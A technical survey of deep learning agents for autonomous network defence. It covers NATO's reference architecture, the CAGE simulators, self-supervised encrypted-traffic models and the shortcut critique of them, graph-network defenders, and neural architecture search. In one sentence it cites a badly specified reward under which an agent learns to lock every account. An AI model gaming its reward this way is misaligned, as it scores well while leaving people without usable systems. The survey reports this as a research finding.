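# Deep learning agents that learn their own representations and architectures and adapt to adversaries in networked operations

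## What these agents are and where the idea comes from

Deep learning agents for network defence are programs that repeatedly observe a computer network, choose an action and carry it out in pursuit of an objective. Each contains a deep neural network, a mathematical function with many numbers that are set by training. The agents face an intelligent opponent who tries to get into the network, stay there unnoticed and do damage, and who changes methods once a defence begins to work. Researchers hope that such an agent can learn for itself how to represent what it observes, perhaps change the structure of its own neural network, and keep learning as the opponent changes. Most of the research concerns defence, and much of it follows military exercises in calling the defender blue and the attacker red.

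### Origins

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began a programme called Deep Learning in 2010, when sensors and communications were producing more data than human analysts could read. According to DARPA's *Deep Learning* (2020), a short retrospective, traditional machine learning passed its input through a single intermediate or "hidden" layer and needed expert knowledge and large sets of hand-labelled examples. The programme's researchers wanted systems with several hidden layers that could learn to detect objects and activities from large amounts of unlabelled data. They hypothesised that the extra layers would produce richer internal descriptions, so that a system could recognise an object from a new angle and would need far fewer examples.

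The results that DARPA lists include a statistical model that learned features of images without human supervision, a neural network that handled both scenes and sentences, and methods for telling apart the several meanings of a word. The programme aimed at surveillance and text. None of the listed results involved a program that chose actions, or an opponent who altered the data in response. (The favourable verdict on the programme's influence is also the agency's own.)

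The agents came from the work of IST-152, a research group on intelligent autonomous agents for cyber defence that NATO set up in 2016. Kott, Mancini and colleagues (2018) published the group's main product, a reference architecture, in *Initial Reference Architecture of an Intelligent Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, and revised it in 2019. A reference architecture is a common plan of software parts and their connections, meant to let products from different countries work together. In a neural network, "architecture" instead means the arrangement of layers and connections.

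The group narrowed its problem to one military vehicle with a few computers on board, at least one of which the enemy has or may have compromised. The agent's job is to find the hostile software and destroy or weaken it. The plan gives the agent five functions: sensing its surroundings and identifying their state, planning and selecting an action, executing the action and checking its effect, exchanging information with other agents or people, and learning. The group describes learning in the least detail. In *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, Théron and Kott (2019) write that the learning function should learn during operation and trigger changes to the agent's own internals. This is as close as the group came to an agent that restructures itself, but they give no method for it, and the 2019 release of the architecture offers only a basic description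 of learning with some examples.

Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, place the same agent on a battlefield full of networked sensors, vehicles and munitions, and their requirements for learning are much harder to meet. An agent could not rely on fixed assumptions about the devices it encounters, so it would have to learn their behaviour during operations. It would have only a few examples to learn from, hardly any of them labelled and some planted by the enemy. Kott and Stump point out that these conditions suit deep learning badly, which owed its rise to ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and which lets each example change the model only very slightly. They hope that the solution will come from methods for applying old knowledge to new surroundings and from "meta-learning", which trains a system to learn quickly. All of it would have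 to run on small processors with little electrical power, since the enemy would interfere with any link to a larger computer.

### The case for autonomy

The main argument for these agents in the papers is that communications may be unavailable. Conventional defence sends data from local sensors to a centre where analysts and large systems look for intruders and order a response. A vehicle cannot depend on such a centre when the enemy is jamming its radio links or its crew is keeping radio silence. Kott and Stump also think it unrealistic to expect soldiers nearby to have the skills or the time to defend it. Because hostile software evolves rapidly, the NATO group concludes that the agent must be able to learn by itself. The last reason is speed. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports on a workshop that the group held in Prague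 in 2017. Participants sketched a decision scheme for planning an agent's actions and wanted it to react "far faster than human reaction time". Defence against advanced threats at the time still relied largely on manual analysis.

De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019), in *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, put these conditions into an invented scenario that lasts 28 seconds. An agent on a soldier's device detects suspicious activity after a fifth of a second and requests instructions from its command centre. It gets no reply, so after three seconds it queries two neighbouring agents, and after ten it stops waiting. At twelve seconds it isolates the hostile program on its own. A late answer from one neighbour then arrives with an invalid signature, so the agent treats that neighbour as compromised, quarantines it and replaces it with a clean copy of itself. The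 authors stress that the timings illustrate only the order of events, not the speed of any real system. Little of this requires learning. The detector in the scenario matches traffic against known patterns, and the authors bring in machine learning mainly to improve later decisions.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) observe in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that companies already use automatic "playbooks", which isolate or reinstall a machine without human involvement when a known signature appears. Speed and a shortage of experts are therefore reasons to automate, and broken network links are a reason to run the automation on the device itself, but only a changing opponent is a reason to use an agent that learns. Even then, a central team could retrain the agent and send out updates wherever the links hold, as they usually do in an office network. The argument for learning on the device is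 strongest on the battlefield, where Kott and Stump also expect learning to be hardest.

None of these authors claimed to have built such an agent. Kott and colleagues called the capabilities "unavailable" to NATO in 2018, and Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, judged that the state of AI did not yet allow an agent that could cope with a real battlefield. The 2019 roadmap allowed about two years for planning and execution, three for adaptive learning, and three or four more for teamwork, human interaction and trustworthiness. Théron and Kott expected no everyday military use for 10 to 15 years. That period has not ended, but the current situation is consistent with their forecast. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose responses come from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method most of this research now relies on.

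### How such an agent works

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The results go to the next layer. Training changes the weights in small steps to improve the final output. The architecture (the layers, their operations and the connections between them) normally stays as the developers made it.

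The numbers in a network's intermediate layers are its representation of the input. Researchers say that a network learns its own representations because these numbers depend on weights set during training, and nobody specifies them in advance. For example, if two quite different patterns in a log both tend to come before an intrusion, training will tend to give them similar numbers in the later layers, because the same response suits both.

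Kott and colleagues give a toy example of how an agent can use such a network. Their agent has three possible actions and can receive four possible pieces of information, called percepts. The network takes in the last two actions and the last two percepts, and outputs an estimate of the value of taking each action next. In the example, the estimates are 0.07, 0.023 and 0.79, so the agent takes the third action. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. Here, the policy is to choose the action with the highest estimated value. Kott and colleagues add that a practical agent might have thousands of possible actions and percepts.

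The agent works in a cycle. It first observes its surroundings through several sources, which the Prague workshop report sorts into network traffic, event logs, hardware sensors, software sensors in the operating system, and information about the mission. It then needs a representation of this data. The report is more cautious here than DARPA's hypothesis, stating that learning methods cannot work on such data raw and that someone must first extract features and convert them into numbers. Next, the policy selects an action. The NATO group's examples are modest, such as checking whether files have changed, running a suspicious file in isolation, or planting a fake password file that raises an alarm when opened. Finally, the agent observes the outcome and, if it is still learning, uses it to adjust its weights.

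Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train the policy. No one supplies the right action for each situation. The agent tries actions and after each one receives a reward, a number that is higher for better results (in network defence it is mostly a penalty), and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 66 papers on this method in computer security, give the standard objective. The agent should maximise its expected discounted reward:

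E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. E is the average over all chance outcomes. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 10 points five steps ahead counts about as much as a loss of 5.9 points now. This matters for a defender because protective measures often cause some disruption immediately and bring their benefits later. Restoring a machine takes it out of service for a while, but it may prevent damage many steps later. An agent with γ close to zero would give that later damage almost no weight, so it would learn not to restore the machine.

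A defender never sees the complete state of its surroundings, although the textbook version of the method assumes that the agent does. An attacker may hold stolen passwords that no sensor can reveal, and a compromised machine can look exactly like a clean one. McFadden and colleagues therefore treat most security tasks as partially observable, meaning that the agent's observations depend on the true state but do not fully reveal it. To act well, the agent needs some form of memory, either an explicit estimate of the hidden state or a neural network that carries information forward from earlier observations.

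### The simulated networks

An agent that learns by trial and error makes too many mistakes to be trained against live intruders on a working network. Rice and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence on learned defenders comes from simulators and small test networks. The most used of these come from the CAGE challenges (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation), a public series in which competitors submit a defending agent. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the series and CybORG, the open-source simulator it runs on.

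The second challenge, CAGE 2, has become a standard small example. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes its network of 13 hosts in three subnets. The user subnet has five hosts, the enterprise subnet has three plus a separate host for the defender, and the operational subnet has four, including the critical server that the attacker is after. Firewalls separate the subnets, so the attacker has to take over several hosts to reach that server. The defender's observation is a list of 52 ones and zeros, four for each host. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) explains that at every step the defender loses points for each host on which the attacker has privileged access, and loses more for more important hosts.

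Two scripted attackers, neither of which learns, carry out most of the attacks. B-line starts with information about part of the network layout and takes the shortest path to the critical server. Meander tries to compromise the whole network on its way there.

Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, rebuilt CAGE 2 as MiniCAGE, a lighter version that runs up to about a thousand times faster when many copies run in parallel. They had found faults in the original, including penalties that only some kinds of intrusion triggered and intrusions that were missing from the defender's observations, so some earlier results may partly reflect those faults. To compare the two versions, they ran six pairings of attacker and defender for 500 episodes each, and the rewards correlated almost perfectly. However, all the defenders followed simple scripts. Emerson, Bates and colleagues argue that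 the pairings together cover the full range of situations, but trained agents are good at finding unusual situations that a script would not reach.

CAGE 4 is larger. According to *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), five defending agents share one reward and divide seven subnets of up to 16 hosts among them, while the attacker keeps a foothold in a contractor's network that the defenders cannot act on. CAGE 4 also includes simulated users whose work the defenders must not interrupt and three mission phases with different limits on communication, according to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), which covers defenders built from language models.

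### What people still set

By "without human intervention", De Lucia and colleagues mean that no person steps in while the agent is operating, whereas DARPA meant that people do less of the work of preparing a system to learn. An agent can have the first kind of independence and almost none of the second, which roughly describes the defenders in the CAGE challenges. The table covers MiniCAGE, along with KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers use as reference points on CAGE 4.

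| Part of the agent | Who sets it today | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | The simulator's authors, and developers who write code around the neural network | MiniCAGE's authors added indicators of malicious scans and of decoys already in place |
| Architecture | The developers | KEEP's developers chose a graph neural network, which computes on nodes and links; H-MARL Expert's chose a hierarchy of policies |
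| Objective | The simulator's authors, through the reward | CAGE 4 charges for users' lost work and for services they cannot reach |
| Permitted actions | The simulator's authors | Emerson and colleagues reduced the choice of decoys to one action per host |
| Training environment | The simulator's authors and the developers | CAGE 4's standard attacker picks its moves from a fixed table of probabilities |
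| Updates | The developers | They stop training, release the weights and test them unchanged |

Training determines an agent's weights, and through them its internal representation and policy, but people design the setup in which training happens, and that setup affects the results a good deal. In CAGE 4, for example, an agent may still be busy with its last action when its next turn comes, and the simulator then discards the new command. The official observation does not show whether an agent is busy, so the developers of both reference defenders added that information in their own code. KEEP usually loses about 191 points per episode. When Rice and colleagues switched off its check for whether an agent is busy, it lost about 100 more, with no change to its weights.

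Even the reward that people set for an agent can be hard to determine. Rice and colleagues found that CAGE 4 subtracts one point for every command to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the challenge's documentation. This penalty accounts for 41.4% of KEEP's total loss. McFadden and colleagues found similar gaps across the field. Only 27 of the 66 papers they examined fully defined the learning problem's states, actions, rewards and rules for how states change. They also give an example of a badly aligned reward under which an agent learns to lock every account, which scores well but is useless.

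The NATO group considered letting an agent learn its own reward function. Kott and colleagues call this a big step towards complete autonomy, but add that the resulting flexibility may not be appropriate everywhere. The agent might also need a person or another agent to teach it with examples of good behaviour, so human judgement would still influence what it learns. The group left people to decide which actions to permit. Rules of engagement would govern destructive actions, which the agent could take only on the computer where it resides. The group accepted that the agent might still break a friendly machine, and weighed this against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. That comparison is much less persuasive for a hospital or a bank.

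Kott and colleagues describe three arrangements for updating an agent. The agent may learn nothing during a mission and rely on what its developers loaded beforehand. It may learn only to gather information for reports, with no effect on its behaviour. Or it may learn in full, so that its policy and even its goals change as it works. KEEP and H-MARL Expert, as released, follow the first arrangement, so the choice of what to release is important. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP with a repaired version of its training program, using three random seeds. One copy matched the released score and the other two fell short, the worse by 125 points, about twice the gap between the two reference defenders.

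## How representations are learned from traffic, logs and network maps

In network security, an expert has usually decided what a learning system examines to find intruders. The expert replaces the raw recording of a connection with a short list of measurements, such as how long the connection lasted, how many bytes went each way, and how much time passed between packets. Engineers call these measurements features, and the work of choosing them feature engineering. The Prague workshop report assumed this work was necessary, and in 2019 a speaker at a US National Academies workshop likewise called it important for success in security.

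Expert features that work well for one task often work poorly for another, and a system cannot use a pattern that its designers did not think to measure. Older tools also searched packets for known signatures, but encryption now makes most packet contents unreadable. Researchers therefore want neural networks to learn their own features from data that is close to raw.

Researchers have tried learning representations from recorded traffic, where a neural network learns from packets without labels, and from maps of computer networks, where a defending agent learns from rewards. Raw logs are used less. In the CAGE 4 simulator, for example, an intrusion detection system reduces its records to two yes-or-no alerts per host before the agent receives anything.

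### Learning from packets without labels

A packet is a short block of bytes, with a readable header that holds addresses and control information and a payload that holds the data. TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, now usually encrypts the payload. Anyone can record millions of packets, but labeling them as "malware" or "video call" takes work. Self-supervised learning works around the shortage of labels by making training tasks from the data itself. *Talk Like a Packet* (2026), an article on such models, lists predicting hidden bytes, putting packets in order and reconstructing a whole connection as typical tasks.

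In the most common exercise, a program first cuts the traffic into tokens, which may be single bytes, pairs of bytes or whole header fields. It then hides some of them. A neural network reads what remains and outputs, for each hidden position, a probability for every possible token. Training lowers a loss that Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, write for single bytes as follows:

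L = −(1/N) Σ log P(uₖ | ũ)

Here ũ is the traffic with some bytes hidden, uₖ is the true byte at hidden position k, and P is the probability the network assigned to that byte. The sum runs over all N hidden bytes in a batch of samples. A true byte assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum. A probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and a blind guess among the 256 possible bytes adds 5.5. To lower the loss, the network must learn regularities in the traffic, such as which values tend to follow one another in a header.

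After this pre-training, developers keep the encoder, the part of the network that turns each packet or connection into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers), and usually discard the part that guesses tokens. They then attach a small classifier and train it on labelled examples, for example to tell 120 websites apart. During this training, they can leave the encoder's weights unchanged, which is called using a frozen encoder, or train the encoder and classifier together, which is called fine-tuning. Only results from a frozen encoder show how much the pre-training contributed, because fine-tuning can overwrite what the encoder had learned.

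ET-BERT applies this method using the design of BERT, a 2018 language model, and treats a packet much like a sentence, with overlapping pairs of bytes as tokens. It trains by filling in hidden tokens and by judging whether two packets belong to the same burst, a run of consecutive packets within one connection. In its developers' tests, it scored 97.5 out of 100 for identifying 120 encrypted websites.

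netFound keeps closer to the structure of network protocols. Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *netFound*, a paper that they later revised to answer the criticism described below, make each token a single header field, such as a port number. The revised model receives neither payloads nor IP addresses. In pre-training, the program selects 30% of the tokens. It replaces most of these with a blank marker and a tenth with random tokens, and leaves another tenth unchanged. The network must restore the originals. It must also detect bursts swapped in from another connection, predict the timing and size of bursts, and predict their direction. Each layer first relates tokens within a burst and then relates summaries of the bursts to one another. The team trained it on traffic from a large US university campus, a collection of four billion connections, and released three versions with 53 to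 663 million adjustable numbers.

### The test of the claims

In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) doubted accuracies of up to 98% on encrypted traffic. Sound encryption makes a payload look random, so training a network to predict hidden bytes from the visible ones should teach it almost nothing. They retested five published models and tested their own, Pcap-Encoder, which they trained to reconstruct packets and answer questions about headers, such as what a packet's destination address is.

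The main change was in how the data was split. Researchers test a model on examples it did not see in training. In earlier work on classifying single packets, they shuffled all the packets before splitting them, so packets from the same connection ended up in both the training and test sets.

A model can use the numbering in TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, to label packets without learning how the traffic behaves. TCP numbers the bytes in a connection, starting from a random number of up to about four billion. Suppose that a recorded visit to a bank's website starts at 2,914,000,000 and a visit to a news site at 731,000,000. If the training data include packets from the bank visit numbered 2,914,001,000 and 2,914,005,000, a test packet numbered 2,914,003,000 almost certainly comes from the same visit, so a model can label it "bank" from the number alone. This fails on the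 next visit, which starts from a different number. Researchers call a pattern that works on the dataset but fails in use a shortcut. The timestamps and acknowledgement numbers in TCP headers can be used as shortcuts in the same way, because they also identify a connection.

The results fell sharply when Zhao and colleagues kept all packets from the same connection together, in either the training set or the test set. The table shows the percentage of individual packets that each model matched to the correct website out of 120. Random guessing would score below 1%.

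| Model | Packets shuffled, whole model trained | Connections kept whole, whole model trained | Connections kept whole, encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4 | 28.0 | 10.9 |
| YaTC | 98.2 | 36.6 | 15.5 |
| NetMamba | 97.4 | 40.7 | 8.8 |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0 | 43.7 | 29.7 |
| netFound (earlier version) | 71.0 | 39.9 | 1.9 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Further experiments on ET-BERT confirmed the cause. With the packets still shuffled, Zhao and colleagues scrambled the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps only in the test packets, and accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. They also replaced ET-BERT's pre-trained weights with random ones and trained it on the leaky data as before. It still reached 97.1%, so pre-training had added almost nothing to the headline result.

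Pcap-Encoder held up much better, but it did not beat older methods. Zhao and colleagues gave hand-picked header fields to several simple models, including LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. They compared the models by macro F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false identifications and counts every class equally. LightGBM scored 82 at identifying websites, against 64 for Pcap-Encoder. The simple models also ran much faster, by up to about two thousand times. Both LightGBM and Pcap-Encoder relied heavily on IP addresses, which often identify a website directly. Without them, LightGBM's score fell to 41 and Pcap-Encoder's to 13.

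The single-packet test puts some of the models at a disadvantage. netFound is designed to take a whole connection as input, and Zhao and colleagues filled that input with up to 72 copies of the same packet, so its result of 1.9% is a poor measure of how well it performs. They also ran a fairer test with whole connections. netFound identified 90.8% of them after full training, the best result of all the models, but only 28.0% with a frozen encoder. The architecture could evidently learn the task from labelled examples, but its pre-trained representation was weak.

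In *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with netFound's, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They compared the vectors that ET-BERT, YaTC, NetMamba and the earlier netFound produce for different connections. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and averages about 0 for random ones. The mean across the four models was 0.86. The encoders produced nearly the same vectors for quite different traffic, which makes it hard for a classifier to tell that traffic apart. Correcting for this raised the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.35 without changing the architectures.

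### The replies and the strongest current models

Liu and colleagues accept much of the criticism but argue that the fault lies with the training methods. They measured how well one byte helps to predict another. The relationship was close to zero in encrypted bytes but much stronger in the parts that TLS leaves readable, such as some of the messages that open a connection, especially between neighbouring bytes. They then scrambled packet payloads in the input to their best model, AlignTraffic, which reads five packets. Scrambling the last four payloads lowered its accuracy at identifying websites from 90% to 89%, while scrambling only the first lowered it to 61%. This suggests that nearly all the useful information in the payload is in the readable opening message. The remaining 61% presumably comes from the headers.

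They also found a flaw in ET-BERT's tokens. ET-BERT turns four bytes a, b, c and d into the overlapping pairs ab, bc and cd. If the program hides bc, b is still visible in ab and c in cd, so the network can copy the answer instead of learning how bytes relate. Liu and colleagues built ByteBERT with the same kind of network and the same training schedule, but made every byte a separate token. With frozen encoders, macro F1 on the 120 websites rose from 11.5 to 48.9.

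AlignTraffic joins ByteBERT to a second encoder that predicts the next byte. Extra training moves the two encoders' vectors closer together for the same connection and further apart for different ones. AlignTraffic reached a macro F1 of 89.2 on the websites with connections kept whole and addresses masked, compared with 58.5 for the best simple model. Its lead ranged from 6 to 31 points across four public tasks. It also outperformed an existing industrial system on traffic from two Chinese cities absent from AlignTraffic's training data, by a wide margin in Xi'an and a very small one in Beijing.

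This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Zhao and colleagues, that simple models always suffice. But AlignTraffic scored only 26 on traffic sent through Tor, which wraps connections in further layers of encryption. It scored 25 on single packets from the 120 websites, while a simple model with expert features scored 64, so an agent that has to react to the first suspicious packet would be better off with the expert features. AlignTraffic also takes about three and a half times as long as ET-BERT to process a sample.

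The revised netFound, the other main reply, repairs a known shortcut in how a public intrusion dataset recorded Heartbleed, an attack that reads a server's memory. ET-BERT, YaTC and Pcap-Encoder detected the attack almost perfectly before the repair and scored practically zero afterwards, while netFound stayed at 99.98. This result is more informative for a defender than any score on websites, because the older models had seemed nearly flawless at detecting a real attack. But netFound's developers ran the comparison themselves and chose which shortcuts to remove.

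With frozen encoders, netFound also did best on a set of 210 mobile applications. The right application was among its top ten predictions 46% of the time, compared with at most 23% for any rival. But when the team trained each model in full, Pcap-Encoder reached 87% and netFound 65%, so the authors overstate the results when they call netFound the top performer across all benchmarks. They did not test which of their design choices mattered, because retraining each variant would have taken thousands of hours of processor time. Their data come from a single campus, and they acknowledge that the model may suit company data centres or other countries less well.

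AlignTraffic and the revised netFound have the best claim to be the strongest traffic models of 2025 and 2026, but neither paper compares the two. The newer *Traffic-MoE* (2026) is trained to predict the next token, as chatbots are, instead of hidden tokens, so that the model learns the order in which protocol messages arrive. *NetVAD* (2026) uses netFound's encoder for intrusion detection and trains only on harmless traffic, so that anything unusual stands out. This comes closest to what a defender needs, because nobody can supply labels for an attack that has not happened yet. Most of the other tests measure whether a model can identify the website or application that produced some traffic, not whether it can detect an intruder, let alone decide how to respond.

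### Learning from a map of the network

The agents that choose responses mostly start from alerts, which an ordinary neural network accepts only as a list of fixed length. In CAGE 2, the list has 52 entries, four for each of 13 hosts. A fourteenth host would add four entries for which the network has no weights. The order of the hosts also matters, because the weights learned for the fifth host apply only to the fifth place in the list. If an administrator renumbers the machines, the network applies the weights learned for one computer to another's alerts.

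A graph neural network takes a network map as input. Each host is a node with a short list of numbers, and a link joins two hosts that can communicate. In each round of message passing, the neural network combines every host's numbers with those of its neighbours.

Take a laptop linked to a file server, which is linked to a database. There is an alert on the laptop, so it starts with 1 and the others with 0. Each host first takes the average of its own value and its neighbours' values:

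- laptop: (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5
- file server: (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.33
- database: (0 + 0) / 2 = 0

The network then multiplies each average by a weight, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. If training has set the weight to 2 and the constant to −0.5, the laptop gets 0.5, the file server 0.17 and the database 0. The file server had no alert of its own, but its number now reflects the laptop's alert. In a second round, the database averages the file server's 0.17 with its own 0 and gets 0.08, so the alert now affects the number for a machine two links away.

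The first round used only two learned weights, 2 and −0.5, and applied them to every host. If someone connects a printer to the file server, the server averages four values instead of three, and the model needs no new weights. The order of the hosts does not matter, because an average is the same in any order. A real neural network keeps many numbers per host and has tables of weights, but these tables do not grow with the number of hosts either.

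King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a standard form of this calculation:

H′ = σ(D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) H W + b)

H holds the hosts' current numbers, with one row per host, and H′ holds the new ones. A records which hosts are linked, counting each host as its own neighbour, and D holds each host's number of neighbours, including itself. W and b are the weights and constants, and σ is a simple function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The paper prints the exponents as plus one half, but the averaging it describes requires minus one half. This form weights neighbours slightly differently from a plain average, so in the example the file server's value before applying the weight and constant would be 0.41 instead of 0.33.

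### Two defenders that use the map

King and colleagues' agent can act on a network of any size, as well as read one, because each action is defined as something done to a particular host. After two rounds of message passing, the same small neural network takes each host's vector as input and scores every action on that host. The agent turns all the scores into probabilities and picks an action. Adding a host only adds more scores. Two rounds carry information across only two links, so one version of the agent also gives every host a summary of the whole network.

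King and colleagues first tested the agents in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator of randomly connected computers. They trained each agent on one network and evaluated it on 50 new ones, where a score of 1 means the attacker never took over a host. On networks of 40 hosts, the version with the summary scored 0.996, while the better of two earlier approaches with fixed lists scored 0.20. When trained on 10 hosts instead of 40, the new agent scored 0.82. The agent trained on 40 hosts scored close to 1 on networks of up to 50 hosts, but its score fell as networks grew beyond that. The version without the summary scored a little lower at 40 hosts but declined more slowly.

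In the original CAGE 2, the graph agents did slightly worse than the two best competition entries, losing 60 and 62 points over six settings while the entries lost 55 and 57. The graph agents' advantage appeared when the network changed. When King and colleagues scrambled the order of all the hosts, the scores of both versions changed by less than 2%. Adding one host also made little difference, but both versions had trouble after the addition of eight users' machines, which nearly doubled the number of targets.

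King and colleagues also built a third agent that used the same message passing but joined the hosts' vectors into one long list at the output. It lost 57 points in the original game, about as few as the competition entries. When the hosts were scrambled, it lost 1,951 points, hardly better than an agent that acts at random. A graph neural network is therefore not enough for a defender to transfer to another network, because every later step must also treat all hosts alike.

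The paper also reports that a small change in the attacker's behaviour ruined the performance of Cardiff, one of the competition's best defenders, but not that of a graph agent. This is weaker evidence for graphs, because Cardiff uses a rule to choose between two specialist policies, and the rule chose the wrong one when the attacker slowed down.

TERLA, presented by Dudman and Bull (2025) in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, solves the size problem with a graph network that adds up the hosts' vectors to get one vector of 70 numbers, however many hosts there are. From these numbers, the agent learns roughly when to take each of five actions: do nothing, check the least compromised host for malware, or, on the most compromised host, remove malware, reinstall the host or set up a decoy. The agent doesn't learn to pick the host. A fixed rule written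 by people does this using the two alerts, and takes the first host on the list if several fit.

Dudman and Bull evaluated TERLA in simulated CAGE 4 over 100 episodes. An agent that did nothing lost an average of 6,650 points per episode, and a standard learning agent with fixed lists lost 2,825. Five TERLA agents, each trained for its own part of the network, lost 2,773, which is no real improvement given how much the episodes varied. A single TERLA agent, trained on all the parts and copied to each, lost 2,048. Both kinds of TERLA agent acted only 6 to 7% of the time, compared with about a third for the standard agent, so they would interrupt users much less in a working network.

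The single agent's gain probably comes in part from its broader experience, which the fixed-list design rules out. The graph's contribution is harder to determine because TERLA changes the input, the actions, the reward and the timing of decisions all at once. Dudman and Bull showed that the standard agent became much worse with the new reward and timing, but they did not try the five targeted actions without the graph. The single agent had also trained on every part of the CAGE 4 network, so it faced random variations in the number of hosts but never a network design that was new to it.

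TERLA is also not close to the best defenders. Dudman and Bull note that the leading CAGE 4 entries used hand-written rules or kept track of past observations and actions. King and colleagues entered five separately trained copies of their agent and finished fifth overall, the best result for a submission without hand-written rules. KEEP, which also represents the network as a graph, loses about a tenth as many points per episode as the single TERLA agent, although the figures come from separate studies.

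### What people still choose

All of these systems learn their features through training. No one specified what ByteBERT should compute from a TLS message, or how much weight King's agents should give an alert on a neighbouring host. But people still make decisions around that learning, and these can matter more than the learning itself.

The choice of tokens is the clearest case, because changing the tokens alone gave ByteBERT its large gain over ET-BERT. TrafficDCNet, a model by Liu and colleagues that serves as the second encoder in AlignTraffic, partly automates this choice by learning where to group bytes into larger units. Its developers still set a target for how strongly it should compress the traffic. With a frozen encoder, it scored 58.8 on the 120 websites, ten points above ByteBERT.

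The training task matters about as much. Liu and colleagues found that dropping the hidden-byte exercise from AlignTraffic's training lowered the frozen encoder's score on the same websites from 64 to 30. Dropping only the comparison of the two encoders' vectors lowered it to 47.

People also choose the data, and no single choice suits every purpose. According to *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026), the useful signal is mostly in the bytes for weakly encrypted malware traffic, but mostly in the sequence of packets for strongly encrypted websites. The revised netFound brings back some expert-designed measurements. Its developers calculate the timing, size and direction of bursts and supply them alongside the header fields. They tested whether a simple classifier could use the frozen vectors to identify a connection's congestion control method, queue handling and competing traffic, all of which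 show mainly in timing. When one task combined all three, netFound scored 0.95 and the best rival 0.62. On congestion control alone, the scores were 0.65 and 0.48. The added burst measurements probably explain much of the difference.

Designers of graph-based defenders also have to choose what counts as a host, what counts as a link and which alerts to attach. TERLA attaches two alerts to each host, one for malicious processes and one for malicious connections. If an intruder triggers neither, the host looks clean, and the agent can only guess at the intrusion from alerts on nearby hosts.

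## How an agent can search for or change its own architecture

Developers chose the architecture of every defender described so far, and training changed only the weights. Théron and Kott wanted an agent that could also change its own internals. Four lines of research are relevant to that goal, though they have little in common technically. In architecture search, a program looks for a good structure before anyone uses the network. A growing network gains units or layers while it learns. Research on learning rules keeps the structure fixed and automates the design of the formula that changes the weights. A self-rewriting agent edits its own program code, though in the best-known case its neural network does not change.

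### Searching before use

*SAND* (2025), which uses architecture search to detect malicious circuits hidden in hardware, divides the method into three parts. The search space is the set of permitted architectures. The search strategy picks which one to evaluate next. Performance estimation gives each candidate a score, which guides the next choice.

If a developer fixes the number of layers at ten and permits five operations in each, one of which passes the input on unchanged, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 candidate architectures. If training each one took an hour, a single processor would need about 1,100 years to train them all. The search also cannot find an architecture outside the search space, so if the developer leaves out message passing between hosts, no search strategy will find a defender like King and colleagues'.

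Zoph and Le (2017), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network to search for architectures. The network generated each candidate layer by layer, their program trained the candidate, and the candidate's accuracy on held-out examples served as the reward. Each reward therefore required a training run, and the search ran on hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs).

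DARTS, a method from 2018, avoids training candidates one at a time. Each layer computes all its candidate operations at once and outputs a weighted sum of the results:

ō(x) = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)

Here x is the layer's input, o(x) is the result of one operation, and αₒ is an adjustable number attached to that operation. The formula for p, called a softmax, turns the α values into positive shares that add up to 1. If all five α values in a layer are 0, each operation contributes 20% of the output. If training moves them to 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the shares become about 56%, 21% and 8% for each of the other three. The program can now adjust 50 numbers in small steps, just as it adjusts weights, instead of choosing among almost ten million architectures. It alternates between adjusting the weights on one part of the data and the α values on another, so that the search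 does not favour operations that merely memorise examples. At the end, it keeps the operation with the largest share in each layer and deletes the others.

That last step is the weak point. In the example, the winning operation supplied only 56% of the layer's output, so the finished network differs from anything scored during the search. Li and Talwalkar (2020) raised a broader doubt about search methods in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. They picked candidates at random from the usual search spaces and did about as well as the leading methods, including DARTS, on two standard tasks, one with text and one with images. Much of the success of earlier methods therefore came from people designing search spaces in which most candidates were good.

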